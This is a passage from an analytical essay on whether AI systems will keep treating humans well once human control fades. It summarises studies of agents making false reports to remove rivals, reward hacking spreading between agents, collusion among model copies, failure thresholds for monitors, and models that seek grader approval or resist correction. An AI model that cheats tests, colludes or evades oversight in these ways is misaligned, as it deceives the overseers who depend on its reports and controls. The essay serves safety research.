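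In some newer experiments, punishment has made cooperation worse. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a game in which an agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by 53 percent of the points each agent had available. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions stayed the same. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested one family of models at six sizes. People's contributions fall as such a game goes on, but the models' stayed flat or rose at every size.

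Bin Tareaf and Teo used small models that run on a researcher's own hardware, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems, but they are evidence against assuming that a system trained on human writing will play these games as people do. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 trials in which AI agents discussed what rules their group should have. The agents often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation would impose. They never proposed that an agent should give up something of its own to punish another, in the way that the men who ambushed /Twi risked their lives.

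### When offenders can make accusations too

Agents can also enforce norms by reporting offenders to someone with the power to remove them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents in each group were misaligned. In one version, the researchers had misaligned them by training them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Any agent could report another, and at first a single report was enough to remove the accused.

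The misaligned agents used false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the group lost its well-behaved agents almost as fast as its misaligned ones. Students in Muscat and Athens behaved similarly when they fined the people who had contributed most. In the fishing simulation, however, the misaligned agents mostly told the truth. An agent that overfished left less for everyone, so even selfish agents gained by reporting it.

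Ye and Steinhardt then tried rules that are harder to abuse. The most reliable one gives each agent a reputation, which determines how much its reports count. If an agent has made v true reports and f false ones, and the penalty factor is 3, its reputation is:

(2 + v) / [3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)]

Each agent's reputation starts at 2/3. After three true reports and three false ones, it is about 0.21. If false reports counted no more than true ones, it would be 0.56. Because each false report counts more heavily against an agent than the last, the agent cannot keep its influence by mixing lies with honest reports. In 11 of 12 tests, this rule ranked first or second among the five the researchers compared.

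The result is encouraging, but the agents had help policing one another. The platform ran a separate model to check accusations and could remove any agent. Foragers had no such authority above them, and a population of very powerful AI systems might not have one either.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Peer enforcement also depends on how agents react when they see someone break a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheat wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

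When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

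Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. In another, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, which reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. By contrast, a forager who watches the band punish a bully already knows how to bully, so he learns only the consequences.

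Warnings worked better, provided they came early. When the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. After the cheat had been accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. In teams with one cheat and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. The Ju/'hoansi also relied on several people speaking up, and complaints from a group were less likely to go unanswered.

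Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in every network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. The share reached only 12 percent when 64 planted honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

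These experiments are a limited warning about AI Leviathans. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the cheat in most of them, and the first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model. The agents could warn others about a cheat but could not punish it. They were working for whoever gave them the problem, and many seem to have taken acceptance as permission. A system that watched a rival seize a power station would have much more reason to object.

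Models also differed greatly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in a newer OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A mixed population might contain some systems that resist a bad example. But Vaid notes that in another team's experiments an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model's resistance in one setting may not carry over to another.

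### Copies do not make independent judges

Members of a forager coalition have different parents, friends and grudges, so they need not all make the same misjudgement. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers set by training, and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a monitor has a 60 percent chance of catching a misaligned system. If five monitors judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If all five are copies with the same blind spot, that chance is still 40 percent. Using models from several developers should help, but less than full independence would, because developers train on much the same public text and use similar methods.

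Copies of a model may also act together without planning to. Bin Tareaf put 24 agents in random pairs and had each propose a name from a list of ten, to see whether the whole group would settle on one. The agents mostly agreed because copies of a model already favoured the same names, whereas people reach such a convention gradually by adjusting to each other. When he showed each agent the list in a different order, agents running seven of the eight models still agreed every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

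This could make a coalition of AI systems easier to form, since its members would need little discussion to act at the same time. It could equally help them collude, and people reading their messages might find nothing suspicious. Hendrycks calls collusion against humans a catastrophic way for a Leviathan to fail. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's code or make promises they cannot break, which politicians under the American Constitution cannot do. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, so a world with a million AI agents could have only three or four independent powers.

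Developers can make collusion harder. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested having differently built systems criticise each other's proposals, giving each only the information its task requires, and erasing its memory between tasks. These precautions make systems less convenient to use, so developers may skip them unless they are already worried about collusion.

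### The tipping point

Even honest and independent monitors can lose control if misaligned systems become too common. Mohseni models a population in which AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share xₐ of their resources, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take a fraction σ of what it has. If z is the misaligned share of the population, it changes at the rate:

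dz/dt = z(1 − z)(xₐ − σq)

Aligned variants are at a disadvantage because they leave a share to humans. Misaligned variants therefore spread whenever the expected sanction, σq, is smaller than that share.

If the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread, because in the model only aligned variants report anyone. Mohseni writes this as q = q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the chance of detection when nearly everyone is aligned. The two kinds of variant then do equally well at a tipping point:

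z† = 1 − xₐ/(σq₀)

Suppose aligned systems leave 10 percent of their resources to humans, the sanction takes half of an offender's resources, and detection starts at 60 percent. The tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.3, or two thirds.

| Misaligned share | Chance of detection | Expected sanction | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 0.27 | die out |
| 50% | 30% | 0.15 | die out |
| 67% | 20% | 0.10 | hold steady |
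| 80% | 12% | 0.06 | take over |

The population can recover from being half misaligned, but that margin shrinks quickly if monitoring gets worse. If detection starts at 30 percent, the tipping point falls to one third. If it starts at 20 percent or below, misaligned variants no longer die out even when they are rare. More generous systems are also easier to displace. If they leave humans 20 percent and detection starts at 60 percent, the tipping point is again one third.

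The formula assumes that misaligned monitors stay silent. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing and chatbot agents did worse and accused the innocent. If misaligned monitors get aligned systems punished as reliably as aligned monitors catch misaligned ones, aligned variants lose an extra 0.3z, and the tipping point in the original example falls from two thirds to one third. The tipping point would rise if misaligned systems instead reported each other, as they did in the fishing simulation.

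Mohseni proposes taking monitors from outside the population they watch. In the example, detection would then stay at 60 percent however many variants were misaligned, and misaligned variants would always die out. But the monitors would have to be either people, who may be unable to follow what the systems are doing, or AI systems different enough not to share the faults of those they watch.

He also simulated what happens as AI becomes more capable and harder to monitor. When the mix of variants stayed fixed, average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level about 75 percent of the way along his path of rising capability. This happened at 68 percent with slow selection among variants and at 29 percent with fast selection.

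All this depends on Mohseni's assumption that variants spread according to the resources they keep. At present, developers decide which models to copy, and customers pay for systems that serve them. Losing customers or being retired counts as a sanction in his model, so an openly greedy system currently faces a high expected sanction. His assumption would fit better if AI systems owned resources and paid for their own copies.

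### The orangutan objection

One objection is that AI systems could keep order among themselves without protecting humans. Trade and law have made most people better off over the last few centuries, but they have done little for orangutans, which cannot make contracts or go to court and have nothing to sell that people can't get more cheaply elsewhere. People keep fairly good order among themselves while clearing the forests that orangutans live in. On this view, humans would be in the orangutans' place among far more capable AI systems. More equality between the AI systems would not help humans, just as orangutans gain little when power is shared more evenly among people.

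The usual reply is that humans, unlike orangutans, already own property and have legal standing, and AI systems could preserve both in their own legal order. In Hanson's version, the systems do this because each fears being robbed next. In another version, they might not bother to exclude humans because a rule that protects every owner is easier to agree on and apply than one with exceptions.

That is a good argument about people, who have trouble agreeing on complicated rules, but it is weaker for AI systems, which could probably handle a rule with an exception for humans as easily as one without. Even people manage such exceptions when it suits them, as when they recognise a cat's attachment to its home but still agree to have the cat neutered.

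Even a rule with no exceptions might leave people exposed, because AI systems would write it to prevent the harms that matter to them. A ban on theft, for example, would not stop them from warming the planet. Enough computing would give off enough heat to harm plants and animals long before it affected machines that could be cooled or moved. Mohseni's more general answer to the legal argument is that if laws still bind AI systems after people lose their leverage, either another AI must be enforcing them or something inside each system must make it obey. In both cases people are relying on an AI's goals, so the law does not remove the need for alignment.

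A better hope is that people could be useful members of the coalition. When two rivals are closely matched, a much weaker third party can decide which of them wins, as the Dissenters did in British politics. If one bloc of AI systems has 50 units of power, another has 49 and humans have 2, any two can defeat the third, so each bloc has a reason to offer humans good terms. But the two blocs can also combine, and then they have no such reason. Humans' bargaining power would depend on lasting rivalry between AI systems, which might lead to a war that people would not survive.

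Hendrycks also wants humans and AI systems to need each other, partly to prevent collusion, but he concedes that humans have little to offer advanced AI. His example of a lasting unequal partnership is coral, which shelters the algae living inside it and receives as much as 90 percent of the organic material they make. Developers could create a similar tie by building systems that cannot work properly or spread unless people are doing well. He expects selection to eventually favor systems without this restriction, because they would be more efficient, but thinks it could help for a time.

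Some AI systems might care about people and use their power to protect them, as people have protected some orangutans. But Mohseni finds that if several systems care about human welfare, each benefits when another supports it, so each would rather leave that to others. In his model, only the most caring systems give anything, and giving slows their growth. If even one system with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to or below the level that only restores people's pre-AI welfare. This version of the model has no sanctions. Caring systems could avoid the result by penalising those that gave nothing, but they would have to start while they still held enough of the power to make the penalties effective.

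## What humans can instil while they still control training

If people cannot count on punishment, dependence or rivalry to restrain a very capable AI system, they have to rely on its own dispositions. Their best chance to influence those is during training, when a developer has more power over a model than any forager band had over a member. A band could mock a man, refuse him meat or kill him, but it could not choose everything he heard. A developer chooses what a model reads and which of its actions earn a reward, and can copy, alter or retire the model.

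### Breeding rather than punishment

Control over training resembles domestication more than punishment by peers. A coalition of foragers could restrain a bully only because nobody was stronger than all the others combined. Breeding doesn't require that equality, only that the breeder be stronger at the time. Belyaev's foxes became tamer even though they had no power over the people who bred them. So even if our ancestors needed rough equality to become cooperative, AI systems might not.

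Training is also more direct than breeding, because a developer can alter an existing model, while a breeder has to wait for an animal with the right temperament to be born.

Breeders often get traits they did not select for, and so do developers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks these side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form, the equation is:

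change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which training makes that answer more or less common, and the covariance measures how much the two vary together. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and training rewards correct answers, not confidence. Confident answers are correct more often, so training multiplies their frequency by 1.2 and that of hesitant answers by 0.8. The covariance is then 0.1, so the share of confident answers rises from 50 to 60 percent.

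The researchers first simulated a simple program that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common even though the reward ignored it, and a trait that accompanied bad actions became rarer. They then tested the equation on small language models. Developers who reward only success at tasks may therefore be changing a model's character unintentionally.

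The comparison with domestication has a serious gap, because foxes, dogs and cattle never became more powerful than the people who bred them. Nobody has seen what a domesticated species does once it is stronger than its breeders. The nearest case is animals that escaped human control. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, and most now hunt for themselves and avoid people. Tameness may fade when nobody selects for it, although the dingoes' ancestors may have been only partly tame.

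### The values developers aim for

Several developers have published what they are trying to instil. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions its models should follow, putting OpenAI's own above those of businesses and users. It also tells models not to pursue survival or resources as goals in themselves. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules and explains the company's reasons, which Anthropic hopes will lead Claude to hold the values as its own. Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current phase of AI development. It treats good values and oversight as insurance for each other, since oversight can catch bad values and good values would still matter if oversight failed.

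*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, gives a more detailed list. The team chose fifteen traits to train, which cover honesty, openness to redirection, avoiding unnecessary risk, protecting human agency and applying fair standards. Two of them are called "power-asymmetry awareness" and "anti-hierarchy governance". Judging by these names, OpenAI has tried to train something like the foragers' dislike of bossiness into its models.

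All of these documents are evidence only of what developers intend.

### What training has changed so far

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested their training by comparing two models that used the same amount of computing. One received only ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5 percent of the data with conversations that tested the fifteen traits. In one conversation, a user cannot find a medical trial that the model cited earlier, and the model earns a high score by plainly retracting the claim.

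The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built for this purpose, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. In another run, the added conversations were only about health, yet the model also improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating at programming. This suggests that the training changed something broader than a set of separate habits.

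The researchers also trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the one with the beneficial training kept more of its good behaviour. This is the most direct evidence that early shaping can survive a later attempt to undo it, though Jagadeesh and colleagues say they still have to work out which part of the beneficial training was responsible. People carried out the later training, so the experiment did not test what the model would do if it gained power over them.

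Developers can also target particular faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They trained small open models for about half an hour at a time, looked at the scores and tried again. A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

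(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60 to 80 percent would therefore score one half. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of several such scores. That mean is zero if any score is zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the seven areas where 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method scored highest of about 150.

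The agents needed good tests to achieve this. When they optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A monitor also found cheating in 2.4 percent of their 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Deception and sycophancy have public benchmarks, but nobody has a comparable test of how a system would treat people it no longer needed.

### Learning to please the grader

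A model that behaves well in training may have learned to do what its developers want, or to do whatever earns a high score from the automated grader that rates its work. These motives are as hard to tell apart as conscience and fear of disapproval in a person whom everyone is watching. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model score equally well, so training does not favour the first.

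Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. They broke it this often:

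| Version of o3 | Believed the grader wanted the task finished | Believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Its honesty now depended mostly on what it thought would be rewarded. The same trend appeared in trivial choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

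Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues approval fails where alignment matters most, when oversight is missing or has lost its leverage. A model that wants approval for its own sake then has none to pursue, and one that sought approval to protect some other goal no longer has a reason to seek it. Such a model would fit the claim that cooperation lasts only while the weaker party keeps some power.

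It is uncertain how common such models are. Developers normally add safety training before they release a model, and this run had none. The effect also did not appear when a blogger tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). So this kind of training does not always teach a model to follow the grader.

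Diverse training might often favour attention to the grader over narrower tricks. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works in only one of them can be useful in about 1 percent of attempts, while attention to the grader can be useful in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reasoning about reward comes to dominate when training is diverse enough, even if it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers hope it will let people test arguments like this one with numbers.

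However, a sincere wish to do what the developers intend is just as general as a wish to satisfy the grader, so variety in training does not by itself favour either. The two lead to different behaviour only where the grader makes mistakes, and in those cases training rewards the model that follows the grader. More accurate grading would reduce this pressure, but harder work is also harder to grade accurately.

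A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning begins may also matter. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Training can reward only behaviour that a model produces, so a tendency that is already common gets more chances to be reinforced. If this holds for large models, developers should try to establish good tendencies before the heaviest training.

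### When helping people pays

Training determines how a system starts out, but its successors may differ as developers or AI systems copy and modify it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model which behaviour would spread under those conditions.

In the model, a lineage is a family of AI systems that share a design or training recipe. Each system either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people or spends everything on making more copies. In an ordinary cycle of training and deployment, helping slows the lineage's growth. But with probability p, a failure such as a fault in the shared weights or a loss of power hits the whole lineage at once, and its members need someone to restore them. If people prefer to restore the systems that helped them, helping insures the lineage against such failures.

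It is not enough for helpful systems to make people richer or more numerous, because every lineage would share that benefit, including those that did nothing for people, while only the helpful lineage would bear the loss.

Suppose that people restore all the helpers and nobody else, and that AI systems cannot restore themselves. Let f be the share of a lineage's members that help. Leaving out the parts that do not depend on f, the lineage's long-run growth rate is:

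p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − fc)

The first term covers failures and the second covers ordinary cycles. Growth is fastest when a small increase in f gains as much in the first as it loses in the second:

p/f = (1 − p)c / (1 − fc)

Solving this gives f = p/c. If a failure happens in one cycle out of 50 (p = 0.02) and helping takes 4 percent of a system's resources (c = 0.04), selection favours lineages in which half the members help. A lineage without helpers would die out at the first failure, but having every member help would use more resources than needed to insure against failure.

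In practice people will sometimes restore the wrong systems, and AI systems may learn to restore themselves. Let s be the chance that people restore a helper and 1 − s the chance that they restore a system that did not help. Let a be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. The favoured share is then:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

If the result is below zero, selection favours no help at all. With the same values of p and c, the shares are:

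| Accuracy of human judgement (s) | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at a fifth of human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 38% | 13% |
| 80% | 17% | 0% |
| 75% | 1% | 0% |

If AI systems cannot restore themselves, they stop helping people once accuracy falls below about 75 percent. With perfect accuracy, they stop once their ability to restore themselves reaches about 51 percent of people's ability to restore them. So AI systems could stop gaining anything by helping people while people were still almost twice as good at repairing them. In this model, AI systems' dependence on people protects people only if the systems get enough extra help by treating them well.

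People can improve these figures by also rewarding helpful systems in ordinary times. If the reward adds a fraction B to a system's normal growth, selection favours lineages in which every member helps as long as (2s − 1)B is at least c. If the accuracy s is 90 percent and c is 0.04, a reward of 5 percent is enough. Customers already do something like this when they pay for useful systems and drop harmful ones.

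Lo and Zhao also show how the conditions for help could disappear. Once a lineage gets more protection per unit of resources from self-repair than from helping people, selection favours switching entirely to self-repair. A growing AI population could also spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly to make a difference. Finally, judging AI systems takes effort, but people who make no effort can still share the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave the judging to others.

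### After control ends

For now, developers can refuse to copy a system they judge to be selfish, but this works only within limits. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping takes 10 percent of a system's resources and developers misjudge one system in ten. Helpful systems do best if the penalty removes between 12 and 56 percent of the copies that a penalised system would have made. Selfish systems still grow faster if the penalty is weaker. If it is stronger, systems that only appear helpful do better than helpful ones, because developers sometimes punish the helpful ones by mistake.

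Suppose that control nevertheless succeeds, and then ends. In the model, the population's past affects which variants remain and how long any change takes, but not which variant grows fastest. If people then restore all systems alike, helpers fall behind by a fraction c in every ordinary cycle. With c at 0.05 and 50 cycles in a human generation, the ratio of helpers to other systems falls in one generation to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, of what it was. If 99 systems in 100 were helpers when control ended, about 88 would be helpers after one generation and 37 after two.

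Helpful behaviour can decline so slowly after human control ends that a society could easily conclude from the first few decades that the training had lasted. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people went on favouring helpers to some extent. One human generation after control ended, the average share of helpful behaviour was still at least 87 percent in each case. It then declined towards 48, 38 and 20 percent, and took a median of between 12 and 45 human generations, depending on the case, to get close to those levels.

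Helpfulness can last in the model without further rewards in one case, when developers have removed every selfish variant. The least helpful remaining variant then takes over, but it may still be fairly helpful. This lasts until a modification or a careless developer introduces a more selfish variant.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They define alignment only by what systems do. The systems in their model have no goals, make no plans and do not notice that they are changing.

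### Systems that protect their own values

That last assumption may fail for a very capable system. A man who loves his children would refuse a drug that made him indifferent to them, even if he would be richer without them. A system that cared about people would have a similar reason to ensure that its copies and successors cared about them too. Animals cannot control what their offspring inherit, but an AI system might be able to compare its successors with itself and discard any that had changed. If it succeeded, its lineage would contain no selfish variants for selection to favour.

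Other lineages could still overtake it. If helping people slows growth by 5 percent per cycle, a rival that gives them nothing and starts at a hundredth of the size catches up after about 90 cycles. A caring system would have to restrain such rivals early or find an advantage that offsets the loss. So Lo and Zhao's result probably does not apply within a lineage that can protect its values, but it may well apply to competition between lineages.

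A system able to protect its values would have the same reason to protect any flaws in them that developers had missed, and to resist when developers tried to correct them. Developers therefore want a system whose values are firm enough to survive corruption but which still accepts correction, and it is hard to have both. The model trained by Jagadeesh and colleagues resisted harmful instructions but could still be steered towards better behaviour, which is encouraging. Accepting a correction that it considers wrong is a harder test, and in the same researchers' evaluations, openness to correction was one of the weaker traits of recent models.

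### Upbringing or obedience

On a hopeful view, training is like upbringing. Parents have almost complete power over a small child and gradually lose it, until the child is stronger. Most people do not then rob their ageing parents, and many look after them for years at considerable expense, even though the two were never equals for long. The broad effects of training on beneficial traits, and the resistance to later corruption, are what one would expect if something similar were possible for AI.

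But children are born ready to become attached to whoever looks after them, and a grown man who mistreated his mother would still have to face his relatives, his neighbours and the courts. A model has no inborn tendency to become attached, and what it has read about love and loyalty is a much less certain basis for attachment.

The darker view is that training produces conduct that suits the period of control and will end with it. Communist governments in Eastern Europe controlled schools, newspapers and careers for about forty years, and in 1989 people who had marched in their parades abandoned those governments within months. But some of the values the governments had taught lasted longer than obedience to them. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans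 did, and estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear.

Each view may be right about a different kind of training. The o3 versions that followed the grader came from a run that rewarded only capability, while the model that resisted corruption had been rewarded for honesty and fairness in many settings. This suggests that which traits last depends a good deal on what developers reward. But Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test whether their model's honesty depended on what it believed its grader wanted, so it might also have learned to follow the grader, which in its case rewarded honesty and fairness.

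More experiments of this kind could show whether a model still behaves well when it believes that its grader wants something else. They cannot fully show how models would behave once people lose power, because a capable model may recognise a test, and the only conclusive test would be to give a system lasting power over people. Lo and Zhao therefore want people to build institutions, while they still have control, that can evaluate AI systems and direct resources to the systems that treat people well. Like any long-term bargains that people might make while they still have leverage, these institutions would help only while people controlled something that AI systems needed.
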